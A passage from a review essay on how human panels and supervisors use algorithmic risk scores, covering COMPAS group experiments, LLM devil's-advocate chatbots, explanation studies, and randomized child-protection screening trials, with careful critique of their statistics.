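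The researchers also looked at whether groups benefited from having members who think differently. Before the main experiment, each person had judged eight similar defendants without COMPAS, which showed how much race and the seriousness of the charge affected that person's predictions. A group counted as diverse if even its two most similar members leaned in opposite directions on at least one of these factors. Diverse groups followed COMPAS less often than other groups (60 percent of the time versus 75 percent) but were no more accurate.

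Diverse groups were also less even-handed with "twin" profiles, which were identical except for race. They were more likely to predict that the white twin would reoffend. Only 13 groups were diverse, though, and the average difference amounts to three more groups favouring the Black twin than the white twin. Chiang and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, and it would be a poor basis for choosing panel members.

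Finally, participants learned the true outcomes and used a pie chart to divide the credit or blame for each decision. People who worked alone divided it between themselves and the AI, and group members also gave a share to their teammates. For correct decisions, people working alone claimed about 10 percent more than an equal share, while group members claimed almost exactly an equal share and gave the AI more credit. For wrong decisions, the two did not reliably differ in how much blame they took relative to an equal share. That is mildly reassuring, since groups could have used the AI as an excuse. But an equal share is a third in a group and a half for someone working alone, and assigning blame on a pie chart is much easier than explaining a mistake to a family.

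### A chatbot that argues with the score

A year later, some of the same researchers tried to make groups more critical. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 350 people worked in 120 groups. This time, members recorded their own predictions before they saw the AI's, and the majority decided each case after the discussion. Both changes follow the usual advice for protecting independent judgement, but nobody worked alone, so the experiment can't show whether they removed the groups' extra deference.

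The researchers trained their prediction model on the Florida records but deliberately left out Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult crimes. On new cases, the model was right 66 percent of the time overall, but only 48 percent of the time for defendants like those left out. An agency's model could have a similar problem if the agency's records covered some groups poorly.

Some groups had no chatbot. The others had one of four versions, all running on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that is now several generations old. Two versions challenged the majority's first opinion and two challenged the AI's prediction. In each pair, one version posted three objections at the start and then stayed out of the discussion, while the other kept replying to members.

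Only the version that kept challenging the AI's prediction made groups significantly more accurate than those without a chatbot. The gain was small, at 0.135 on a standardised scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.269. One barely significant result among four versions tested is weak evidence. The gain came mainly from familiar kinds of defendant rather than from the model's blind spot, and the chatbot did not significantly reduce how often groups followed wrong predictions.

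This may be because the chatbot had the model's prediction but no information about which defendants were missing from the model's training data. It could ask whether the model was biased, but it couldn't tell the group that the training data included no one like the defendant they were assessing. Chiang and colleagues suggest giving the chatbot that information. A human panel would need it too, to know when to distrust a score.

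Members who had argued with this chatbot rated their own performance lowest, although their groups were the most accurate. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 in groups without a chatbot. Human devil's advocates have similarly improved decisions but increased conflict. A manager who judged panels by members' opinions of the meeting might end a practice that makes them more accurate.

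### Pairs with uncertain facts

Groups do not always rely on the AI more when a decision gets harder. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt!*, asked 128 pairs to choose the best of ten travel routes. Each person first chose alone, and the pair then compared answers, saw the AI's recommendation and agreed on a final choice. The AI was right in two of each pair's three tasks.

Some pairs had exact facts about things like traffic and weather, and others had only ranges or probabilities. Pairs with exact facts were right 91 percent of the time and agreed with the AI 65 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent and 43 percent for pairs with uncertain facts. The pairs with exact facts did much better than the AI, but the others would have been right more often if they had copied it.

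Individuals' first choices were already right 87 percent of the time with exact facts and 45 percent with uncertain ones, so the AI's advice and the discussion together added only 4 to 6 percentage points. Nobody received the advice without a partner, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Making people choose first may have helped them resist wrong advice in the easier tasks, but it may also have made them too attached to their own answers in the harder ones. The experiment did not test that explanation. If it is right, Douglas County's practice of having a team form a view before it sees the score could lead the team to ignore a useful score when its own information is poor. Planning a trip is very different from judging a family, though, and the pairs had no reason to fear the consequences of a mistake.

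### Support for the person who disagrees

Some panel members may doubt a score but not feel safe saying so. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, proposed a chatbot for them. A junior member could send it a private message, and the chatbot would reword the message and post it to the group as its own opinion. It would also post objections it had generated itself, so nobody could tell which came from a person. The 2025 paper only described the design.

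*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 people in Korea. As in the earlier experiment with an AI devil's advocate, each of the 24 groups had three "seniors" and a "junior" whose bonus they would decide. Each group chose a contractor and a candidate for promotion. The seniors' instructions led them to prefer safe choices, while the junior's favored bold ones. Each group made one decision without AI and the other with a chatbot. In half the groups the chatbot posted only its own objections, and in the rest it also passed on messages the junior sent it privately. Only the juniors knew about this private channel.

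The private channel backfired. Juniors who had it rated how safe they felt speaking up at 3.17 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.25 in discussions without AI. They wrote somewhat longer messages, but many felt that the group overlooked their points when a chatbot posted them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The channel was also slow because the chatbot posted only after every eighth message.

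Juniors were more satisfied with the outcome and felt less excluded when the chatbot posted only its own objections, though they felt no safer speaking up. Across all the discussions, about 80 percent of the decisions still matched what the seniors wanted. Neither task had a right answer, so the experiment measured how people felt about the discussion rather than whether the chatbot improved decisions. Each version had only 12 juniors.

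Anonymity protects people from the consequences of disagreeing, but it can also make their arguments less persuasive. The Delphi method partly avoids this problem because experts know that the comments come from other experts. A stronger language model might phrase a junior's objection better, but the seniors who ignored it did so because of its apparent source.

This contrasts oddly with the groups that let COMPAS settle their disagreements, perhaps because people give an AI's opinion more weight when they are undecided than when a majority has already made up its mind. If so, a chatbot's objections would be least effective in meetings where most members already agree, which is where they are most needed.

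### Whether seeing the inputs helps

All of the groups that used COMPAS could see the inputs, but this did little to help them understand the model. When Chiang and colleagues asked participants to rate how much each input influenced the model's predictions, the average correlation with the true pattern was 0.05 for individuals and 0.10 for group members, where 1 is perfect agreement. A reviewer cannot tell from a defendant's age and criminal record alone how much weight the model gives to each.

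An explanation can supply that missing information by showing which inputs raised or lowered a prediction. The experiments on explanations described below all tested people working alone, so they cannot show how a panel would use the same explanations.

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked people to identify someone's occupation from a short biography with the help of an AI. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI's recommendation. When the highlighted words were plainly about gender and irrelevant to the job, people tended to override recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes. When the words looked relevant, people were more likely to accept incorrect recommendations that fitted those stereotypes. The explanations did not help people tell correct recommendations from incorrect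 ones.

Reviewers who try to spot an unfair score by looking for an objectionable input may react strongly to race or gender even when the recommendation is right, and miss a proxy that looks sensible, such as a record of public benefits.

### Discussing the inputs one at a time

In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried something closer to a panel discussion, although each participant talked only with an AI. Participants predicted whether an applicant would be admitted to a graduate programme. They set a slider for each fact about the applicant, such as grades, to show how much it raised or lowered the chance of admission. They then saw the AI's sliders next to their own and could discuss any that differed.

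The AI could also change its mind. It took a weighted average of the two positions on a fact:

new AI view = [(1 − U) × AI view + S × human view] / (1 − U + S)

Here U is the AI's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, and S is the strength of the person's argument. The underlying model added 11 percentage points to US applicants' chance of admission because they were from the US. Suppose a participant argues that this should count for nothing, the AI's uncertainty is 0.4 and the argument's strength is 0.3. The AI then reduces the advantage to (0.6 × 11 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.9, or about 7 points. As with any override, the next US applicant would still start with the same 11 points.

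The experiment compared 48 people who used this system to discuss the inputs, 51 who saw the AI's recommendation with an ordinary explanation, and 54 who had no AI. Ma and colleagues chose difficult cases, on which the AI was right half the time. People who discussed the inputs were right 59.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.4 percent for those who saw ordinary explanations. They followed 47 percent of the AI's wrong recommendations, while the ordinary-explanation group followed 65 percent. The two groups were about equally likely to reject a correct recommendation.

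However, they were not significantly more accurate than people with no AI. The discussion seems mainly to have prevented the harm that a poor AI with an ordinary explanation might have done. The study also did not measure whether people treated US and Asian applicants more equally, so it provides little evidence on whether discussing an unfair input leads to fairer decisions.

### Showing reviewers a chart of the bias

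A more direct approach is to tell reviewers that the model is biased. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people decided whether to grant parole to defendants based on the Florida records. They made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The chart showed the overall bias as a line and each input's contribution as a bar.

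The researchers describe a way to calculate those bars for a real model. Suppose a model's recommendations to deny parole are right 70 percent of the time for white prisoners and 50 percent of the time for Black prisoners, a gap of 20 points. An analyst shuffles one input, such as the number of earlier crimes, so that each prisoner gets someone else's value. If the average gap after many shuffles is 8 points, that input contributes 12 points to the original gap. The same calculation could help a review panel because it can detect inputs that look harmless but act as proxies. In the experiment, though, the recommendations were simulated, and a random number generator produced the figures in the charts.

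Accuracy stayed at about 60 percent throughout. Daish and colleagues report that the chart made decisions fairer, because the average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white prisoners fell from 27 points without AI to 11 points with the chart. But the researchers measured the size of each person's gap without regard to its direction, and gaps measured this way shrink as the number of decisions grows, even if nobody is biased. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart.

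If a person is right 60 percent of the time for both races but judges only four prisoners of each race, luck alone will produce an average gap in accuracy of about 27 points. The average gap shrinks as the number of prisoners grows.

| Condition | Decisions per race | Gap expected from luck alone | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 27 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 8 | 19 points | 17 points |
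| AI recommendation and bias chart | 16 | 14 points | 11 points |

The researchers say that a simulation before the study showed no significant effect from the unequal numbers. But the reported gaps are too close to what chance would produce to be good evidence that the chart reduced bias. An experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition could show whether it did.

The other apparent benefit has a similar weakness. The share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45 percent without AI to 63 percent with the chart. But half the prisoners in each condition went on to reoffend, so people who are right 60 percent of the time overall must be right in more than half of their combined denials. The 45 percent is probably an average of each person's percentage, which can be very unstable when someone denies parole only once or twice.

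Participants also found the version with the chart harder to use, scoring its usability at 65 out of 100, compared with 73 for the AI recommendation alone. When asked about the chart, they correctly identified the amount of bias 65 percent of the time and its direction 60 percent. A panel that relied on such charts would need training, or at least a member who could explain them.

### Professionals and the wider evidence

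Professionals, like untrained participants, have had trouble overseeing AI. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each person made hiring or lending decisions alone, with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either AI, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices were less biased by gender but still affected by their own prejudices. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

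That last point matters for panels because people with the same employer may share priorities. Adding members would not help if they all thought fairness was somebody else's job. For these overseers, the choice of model did more for fairness than having a human reviewer.

The results on accuracy are also consistent with *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

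The AI systems in those experiments are now old, and newer ones may give better advice or explain it more clearly. But a more accurate AI doesn't necessarily make a human reviewer more useful. If the AI is more accurate than the reviewers, each improvement leaves fewer errors for them to catch and more correct predictions that they could wrongly override.

### What the laboratory leaves out

The participants in the group experiments were strangers who typed to each other for about an hour. A wrong answer cost them at most a small bonus. A caseworker who wrongly closes a report may have to live with a child's death, and one who investigates needlessly may frighten a family. Such stakes could make people examine a score more carefully, or more reluctant to contradict it for fear of being wrong.

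The models were also easy to take in because their eight inputs fit on one screen, whereas Douglas County's developers started with hundreds. People who could not work out which of eight inputs mattered most would be unlikely to do better with dozens, unless someone selected and explained the important ones.

The most important difference is what the members know. In the COMPAS experiments, everyone in a group read the same profile, and nobody had met the defendant or could call a probation officer. When the 2024 chatbot pressed people to consider facts that were not in the profile, some mocked it because they had no way to find them out. The groups could not discover a telling fact the model lacked, such as a broken leg. They could catch an error only by weighing the same eight facts better than the model did, the task people have done worst at since the earliest comparisons with formulas.

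## Field trials in child protection teams

Unlike the laboratory groups, a child protection team has the new report, and sometimes a colleague who has met the family, so it has a better chance of catching a score's mistakes. Four studies have compared child protection decisions made with and without a risk score. A team saw the score in three of them, and a supervisor saw it in the fourth, in Northampton County.

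Grimon and Mills ran the most informative of the four, because they could use hospital records to see what happened to the children afterwards.

### A trial that hid the score at random

The trial ran for 17 months, from November 2020 to March 2022, in the large Colorado county where teams hear the score before they deliberate. The first time a family came up, the software randomly assigned it to have a score or not. For families without a score, the screen stayed blank and the note-taker wrote "No Score". The meetings were otherwise the same, and teams discussed families with and without scores on the same day.

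Families in this system often split up and recombine, so the software assigned each mother to a group and gave her children the same status. Children kept that status if somebody reported the family again, and the average child appeared in just over two reports during the trial. Grimon and Mills could therefore compare children whose teams had a score at every report with children whose teams never had one.

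A coding error overwrote some of the random assignments in the first few months, so Grimon and Mills dropped 238 children from the analysis. The attempted fix introduced another error, which affected children with no mother on file. The software assigned each of these children separately, but gave the whole family a score if any one of them was due to have one. Three such siblings therefore had a one-in-eight chance (½ × ½ × ½) of going without a score, instead of one in two. The analysis corrects for this by accounting for the number of siblings in these families.

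After these and other exclusions, 4,681 children from 2,832 reports remained. The two groups looked similar at the start, including in their earlier hospital visits. Teams recorded the score for 73 percent of the children who had one, and may have looked at it for others.

### Less harm, mostly among a few children

Teams investigated about 30 percent of the children whether or not they saw a score. Seeing a score didn't make their decisions noticeably faster either. A decision took about 20 minutes on average, and the estimated saving of one minute could easily be due to chance. Grimon and Mills had listed both the investigation rate and the time per decision as main outcomes in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists file their plans for a trial in advance.

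The children's health did differ. Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit that can point to abuse or neglect: high-priority visits, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, exposure to drugs or other substances, intentional injuries, and visits for which a doctor recorded maltreatment. They left out visits in the first 30 days after the report, because an investigation can itself send a child to the doctor. They put each count on a common scale by subtracting the average for children without a score and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely children vary. The harm index is the average of the six scaled counts.

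Children whose teams had access to the score were 0.05 standard deviations lower on this index (p = 0.046). A 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.10 to just below zero, so the true effect could be twice as large or close to zero. Injury admissions fell by 21 percent, from roughly 160 to 126 per 1,000 children, but this result was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.068).

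The index weights rare events heavily. In the paper's January 2025 version, children without a score averaged 0.21 injury admissions and 0.013 admissions with a maltreatment code. If no child had more than one of each, a child with an injury admission would be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average for injury admissions, and a child with a maltreatment-coded admission would be about 8.7 standard deviations above the average for those.

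The improvement was therefore concentrated among the children who suffered most. Access to the score prevented about two thirds of the cases in the worst 1 percent of the index, or roughly 20 children. In the January 2025 sample, the child with the highest index value was 29 standard deviations above the mean. One such child in a group of about 1,700 raises the average by 0.017 standard deviations, more than a quarter of the effect reported at the time.

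That does not mean the result was due to chance. Grimon and Mills also ran a test that allows for extreme cases. They reshuffled the group labels many times and got a difference this large only about 4 percent of the time. But when they recorded only whether a child had each kind of visit, not how many, the estimated improvement shrank to 0.038 and was no longer statistically significant. The score may have helped teams find a few children in serious danger without doing much for the rest.

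Two other checks help test whether the fall in harm is real. Parents who feared another report might have avoided hospitals, which could have hidden some harm, but total hospital visits barely changed. Grimon and Mills also looked at children who should have had a score but whose teams tried and failed to look it up. These children did no better than those without a score, which is consistent with the benefit coming from seeing the score. But there were too few of them for a firm conclusion, and the margin of error includes an improvement of 0.05.

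The plan filed before the trial listed the hospital outcomes but didn't specify how to combine them. Grimon and Mills tried several other ways to combine them, and most gave a p-value between 0.04 and 0.10, so the evidence is fairly consistent but of borderline statistical significance.

If the tool did spare 20 children from maltreatment, it paid for itself. Grimon and Mills put the cost to the public at $62,500 or more per maltreated child, which gives savings of $1.25 million, against about $280,000 to build and run the tool for two years. They acknowledge that many of these children may already have been victims, so the saving could be smaller, though even a quarter of $1.25 million would exceed the tool's cost.

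### Why the 29 percent figure became 21

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Grimon and Mills report that injuries fell by 21 percent. People who know of the trial have probably heard the earlier figure of 29 percent, which comes from the January 2025 version and was still in the abstract of the August 2025 revision.

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the hospital analysis | 3,431 | 4,681 |
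| Kinds of hospital visit in the index | 5 | 6 |
| Change in the harm index | −0.061 | −0.050 |
| Change in injury admissions | −29% | −21% |
| p-value for injuries | below 0.05 | 0.068 |

The earlier analysis covered only children who entered the trial in its first year. Including later entrants would tend to hide a real effect, for two reasons. The hospital records end in June 2022, so the last children to enter had only about three months of records. The county also started showing scores for every family once the trial ended, which would have made the two groups more alike. The smaller figure, for all 4,681 children, is therefore not necessarily closer to what permanent access to a score would achieve. But it is safer to quote, because the advance plan had not mentioned restricting the sample, and researchers who choose a sample after the fact can unintentionally pick one that makes the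 results look better.

In an earlier draft, giving teams the score had also seemed to slightly weaken the link between a high score and an investigation, the opposite of what would be expected. Grimon and Mills traced this to 544 children whose reports had gone to an overflow meeting where nobody consulted the tool. When they removed these children, the pattern disappeared.

### Gaps between groups

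When teams didn't have the score, Black children, Hispanic children, low-income children and girls suffered more harm than other children. All four gaps were smaller when teams had the score.

| Group | Children in the trial | Gap in harm index without the score | Estimated change in the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 170 | 0.38 | −62% | 0.55 |
| Hispanic | 816 | 0.18 | −82% | 0.16 |
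| Girls | 2,452 | 0.09 | −80% | 0.10 |
| Families receiving food stamps | 2,977 | 0.11 | −55% | 0.17 |

These are large reductions, but none is statistically significant. All four results are in the same direction, but they provide less evidence than four separate results would because the groups overlap. A Hispanic girl whose family receives food stamps, for example, counts in three of the rows, so a handful of badly harmed children could change the results in several rows at once. Grimon and Mills also added the comparison of girls and boys after filing their plan.

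When teams could not see the score, they investigated Black children about 19 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores. Among children with below-median scores, the gap was 43 points, and it almost vanished when teams could see the score. Among children with above-median scores, the gap was about 11 points and stayed roughly the same whether or not teams could see the score.

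This result is tentative. Only 170 of the children were recorded as Black, and the smallest of the groups compared had 23. In a group that size, one child changes the rate by more than 4 percentage points, and siblings usually share one decision. The result also weakens under reasonable changes to the analysis. When Grimon and Mills added hospital records of race, the estimated reduction fell to 22 points and was no longer significant. It was also not significant in the analysis they had planned in advance, which used the full 1 to 20 score instead of splitting it at the median. Across all Black children, the gap fell by an estimated 13 points, with a margin of error larger than the estimate.

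Grimon and Mills found no evidence that low-scoring Black children came to more harm when teams saw the score, but there were too few of these children to rule out an increase.

### How a score can help a team that does not follow it

Teams that saw the score did not investigate high-scoring children more often, which is surprising if one thinks of the score as advice. These teams could have counted a family's history twice, once in the score and once in the file, but there is no sign that any double counting led to more investigations.

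Teams that saw the score seem instead to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Grimon and Mills tested this by comparing the children whom teams in each group did not investigate. The trial randomly assigned families to the two groups, so both began with about the same mix of danger. If the uninvestigated children in one group later turned out to be safer, the teams in that group must have sent investigators to families in more danger. In the January 2025 version, children left uninvestigated by teams with a score were 0.074 standard deviations lower on the harm index than those left uninvestigated by teams without one, a difference just short of the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

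Investigators' findings also fit this. They found injuries on 6 percent of the children they visited when the team had no score and about 11 percent when it had one. The investigators did not have the tool, so they had no obvious reason to examine one group more closely.

To find out what had changed in the meetings, Grimon and Mills searched the teams' notes for certain words. The share of notes that mentioned siblings, other children or custody rose from 59 to 63 percent, and the share with words about time, such as "new", "current", "prior" and "emergency", rose from 65 to 69 percent. They interpret this to mean that the score summed up the family's past, so the team could focus more on who lived with whom and what had changed recently. The gains were concentrated in the more complex cases, including those where the team's notes expressed uncertainty.

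This is plausible, but the notes are weak evidence for it. A change of 4 points is small, and the list of time words includes words for both past and present, so the count would also rise if a team focused more on old reports. The screen lists a separate score for each child, which might lead a note-taker to mention siblings even if nobody had thought harder about them.

Grimon and Mills also offer a simple mathematical model of how a score could help. A team gets a noisy impression, m, of a child's true risk. It knows that impressions can mislead, so it pulls its estimate towards the average risk, α:

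estimate = (1 − γ) × α + γ × m

The weight γ is the variance of true risk divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. Suppose the two variances are equal, average risk is 10 on some scale, and the team's impression of a child is 16. Then γ is ½ and the estimate is 13. If a score halves the variance of the noise, γ rises to ⅔ and the estimate to 14, because the team relies more on what it has learned about this child and less on the average.

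The same formula shows how less noise could reduce racial bias. Suppose the team wrongly believes that the average risk for Black children is 14 when it is really 10, and its impression of a particular Black child is 4. With γ at ½, it estimates the child's risk at 9 instead of the 7 it would have reached using the correct average. If less noise raises γ to ⅔, it estimates about 7.3 instead of 6, so the excess caused by the false belief falls from 2 to about 1.3.

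In this example, halving the noise removes only a third of the bias, but in the trial the gap among low-scoring children almost disappeared. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score may also have changed how teams compared children, so that they thought of a low-scoring Black child as one of many low-scoring children. From talking to social workers after the trial, they got the impression that a low score might give a team the confidence to close a report.

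### A simulated agency that only follows the score

These results do not show that a team is better than the score alone. The trial had no cases decided by the score alone, because the law does not allow this. Some allegations require an investigation whatever the score, and a high score is not enough to justify one. Grimon and Mills therefore used children from the group without scores to simulate an agency that always accepts the score.

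1. Rank the children by score, which the software had calculated but not shown.
2. Assume that the agency investigates the top 30 percent, the same share as the real teams.
3. Compare each of these decisions with what the real team did.
4. Where the two agree, use the child's actual harm index.
5. Where the team investigated but the score would not have, assume that the child would have been no worse off without the visit.
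6. Where the score would have investigated but the team did not, subtract a guessed benefit from the child's actual harm, without going below the level of a child with no relevant hospital visits.

An invented example with 100 children shows how this works.

| | The score would investigate | The score would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| The team investigated | 10 children: harm known | 20 children: assume no extra harm |
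| The team did not | 20 children: subtract a guessed benefit | 50 children: harm known |

Suppose only 6 of the 20 children the score would have added had any relevant hospital visits, so the other 14 cannot improve. If an investigator's visit lowers harm by half a standard deviation for each of the 6, the average over all 100 children falls by 6 × 0.5 / 100, or 0.03 standard deviations. If it lowers harm by a full standard deviation, the average falls by 0.06. The real teams with scores reduced average harm by about 0.05.

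Nobody knows how much a visit lowers harm, so Grimon and Mills tried a range of values. The real teams with scores had better outcomes than the simulated agency if a visit lowers harm by less than one standard deviation, and about equal outcomes if it lowers harm by more. One standard deviation would be a very large benefit, about twice the difference in harm between children in foster care and other children. At realistic values, however, the difference between the teams and the simulated agency was within the margin of error.

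The fifth step favours the score. It assumes that visits would help the children whom the score would add, but that no child would be harmed by losing a visit, even a child whom an investigator actually saved from harm. A team that at least matches the score under these assumptions has done reasonably well.

In another respect, the simulated agency is a weak comparison, because it decides whether to investigate a report without knowing what the caller said. The developers left the new allegation out of the model, partly so that workers would still have something to contribute. A model that could read the report might do much better. Grimon and Mills also simulated an impossible agency that knew which children would later suffer the most harm. It outperformed the real teams if a visit lowers harm by more than half a standard deviation, so there was room for a better model to improve on them.

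They also tried a milder rule, which requires the agency to investigate the highest scorers but otherwise leaves teams free to decide. Teams without access to scores had left alone some children who scored 20, and those children went on to average almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than the typical child. A compulsory visit might have helped them. When teams could see the score, the children they left alone at that score averaged only 0.1 standard deviations more harm. These teams had apparently found most of the children whom the rule would have caught, although the drop had a p-value of 0.07.

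The simulation is more reliable about who would receive visits, since that requires no guess about how much the visits would help. An agency that followed the score would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams did without the score. For all four groups in the earlier table, teams with the score came closer to equal investigation rates than the simulated agency, though some of these differences are imprecise. The score alone would not have made investigations more equal in this county, though it appears to have done so when teams used it.

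### Both groups had a panel

Grimon and Mills randomized access to the score, but every family in the trial had a panel. The lack of a comparison group without panels is the trial's main limit as evidence about whether they help.

| Who decides | With the score | Without the score |
|---|---|---|
| A team | Observed | Observed |
| One caseworker | Not tested | Not tested |
| Nobody, the score decides | Simulated | Not applicable |

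The trial is therefore good evidence that a panel can benefit from a score. The case against simply accepting scores depends on the simulation. A single experienced caseworker who saw the score and read the same file might also have done just as well as the five-person panel, in a fifth of the staff time.

The closest evidence on that point comes from differences in team size. Most teams had four to six members, depending on the day. The score appeared to reduce harm more in larger teams, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference. Larger teams did have clearer gains for some of the disadvantaged groups. But team size was not randomized, and days with more staff available may differ in other ways, such as how rushed everyone is, so these results don't give a county enough reason to add members.

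### Douglas County

Douglas County's own randomized trial began in February 2019 and lasted a year, according to *Douglas County Decision Aid* by the Centre for Social Data Analytics. The Centre, a research group in New Zealand, built the tools in both Colorado counties. Three independent researchers, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, evaluated the trial in a paper on whether having the tool changes caseworkers' decisions to investigate. The paper is listed in an American Economic Association conference programme. All three also worked with Eiermann and others to transcribe the county's meetings.

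This trial randomly assigned which team had the tool on which day, so a family reported twice might have a score the first time and none the second. With even odds, about half of the families reported twice would have one report with a score and one without. This design works well for measuring how a score affects the team's immediate decision. It is less suited to measuring how the child fares over the following year, because so many children would belong partly to each group.

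Workers who are given a score sometimes intervene more overall, or replace one kind of intervention with another, because they do not consider missing a child at risk and making a needless visit equally bad. Grimon and Mills mention the Douglas County evaluation when they explain that this did not happen in their own county. Their passing comparison is too slight to support a firm conclusion about Douglas County, but it is a reason not to assume that every team given a score will investigate the same number of families and choose them better.

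### Mornings and afternoons

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses an accidental technical limit in a large county in the western United States. Screening teams there met in the morning and afternoon, but the computer system could show the score only in the morning. Each team had a supervisor or administrator in charge and up to three caseworkers. The data cover about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, counting a child once for each report.

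Morning and afternoon cases might differ even without the tool, since a report that waits overnight may not be like one that arrives at noon. Haim and Vaithianathan therefore compared changes over time. As an invented example, suppose that after the tool arrives, morning teams go from investigating 40 percent of low-risk children to 35 percent, and afternoon teams go from 42 percent to 41. The estimated effect of the tool is the morning drop of 5 percentage points minus the afternoon drop of 1, or a reduction of 4 points. The method works if mornings and afternoons would have changed by the same amount without the tool, an assumption that makes it less certain than a comparison based on a coin toss.

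Morning teams with the score became somewhat less likely to send low-risk reports for investigation. When they did accept a report, they were more likely to choose the less intrusive of two tracks, which the county calls an assessment. The score had no such effect on higher-risk reports. All the effects were small and mostly appeared in the first months. The paper deserves credit for reporting such modest results, because Vaithianathan led the development of the tools that Grimon and Mills and the Douglas County researchers studied.

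### A supervisor instead of a team

The score changed the agency's decisions most plainly in the Northampton County trial, which covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors there decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports that supervisors who received a score alongside the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided them with more services, but changed little for children at lower risk.

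Children whose supervisors had the score were the subject of fewer later reports of maltreatment. This is encouraging, but a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher might have reported, so more placements could reduce later reports even if some were unnecessary. Hospital records would help distinguish children who are safer from those who have only been moved. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

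### Where the studies agree and clash

| Study | Who saw the score | How access varied | Main results with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Teams of about five | At random, by household | Same investigation rate, less hospital harm |
| Douglas County trial | Teams | At random, by team and day | Possibly more intervention, or a different mix |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Teams of up to four | Mornings but not afternoons | Fewer low-risk investigations, more use of the lighter track |
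| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors | At random | More placements and services at the highest risk, fewer later reports |

Neither of the randomized trials with results on race found that a score widened racial gaps, which was one of the main fears about these tools. The gaps may have narrowed in the Colorado trial, but that result depends on very few children. In the two larger team studies, teams did not start investigating high-scoring children more often. So far, the evidence from screening teams gives little support to critics who expected workers to follow the score automatically.

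The studies differ on how people use the score. The teams Haim and Vaithianathan studied closed more low-risk reports when they had the score. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, teams did this only for Black children. For other children with below-median scores, the investigation rate was 3 percentage points higher with the score than without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The supervisors in Northampton County instead did more for the children at highest risk.

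In the laboratory, groups followed COMPAS more closely than individuals did. The field results look like the reverse, since supervisors moved towards the score and teams mostly did not. But the supervisors and the screening teams made different decisions, so these results do not establish that real panels resist automation bias because they have real information to discuss. A team deciding whether to investigate a report must first determine whether the allegation meets a legal definition, and a high score cannot justify an investigation without such an allegation. A supervisor deciding how much attention an existing case needs has more room to act on risk. To separate the effect of the panel from that of the decision, an agency would have to give the same score to teams and to individual supervisors for the same kind of decision.

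The outcomes also differ. In the Colorado trial, harm fell with no measurable change in foster care placements, and the drop in later reports was too small to distinguish from chance. In Northampton County, placements rose and later reports fell. Both agencies may have protected children better, one by choosing different families to visit and the other by doing more for families it already knew to be at high risk.

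One further disagreement could matter to any county thinking of adopting a score. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the effects faded, and they suspect that workers went back to their established routines and their own judgment. When Grimon and Mills divided the children in their trial into four groups by date of entry, the score had no visible benefit for the last group. They point out that these children had the shortest hospital records, which may well be the whole explanation. But the same pattern would appear if teams had gradually stopped paying attention to the score.

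## What recorded meetings and case records show

The trials measured what happened after teams saw a score, but not how the teams talked about it. The best evidence on that comes from Douglas County, which let researchers film its screening meetings soon after it introduced its tool. Eiermann and colleagues had 52 meetings on video but could transcribe only 41, because the other recordings had not saved properly. The 41 meetings covered 207 reports, about five each. Only some of these reports went to a team with the tool, and the paper does not say how many, which makes some of its findings hard to weigh.

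Eiermann and colleagues doubt that being recorded made staff censor themselves much. The staff did not know what the researchers wanted to find out, and they chatted freely about their own lives, though in at least one meeting they remarked that researchers were watching.

### Twelve minutes per report

Teams spent 12.15 minutes on an average report, but the time ranged from 1 minute to 40.

| Stage | Average minutes |
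|---|---|
| Reviewing the family's past contact with child protection and the courts | 3.06 |
| Reviewing the new report | 4.51 |
| First deliberation | 2.84 |
| Everything else | 1.74 |
| Total | 12.15 |

The "everything else" row is the total minus the other stages. It covers the final decision and, for teams with the tool, the score. Teams with a score may have spent longer than average on this part, but they still had little time to work out why a score looked wrong.

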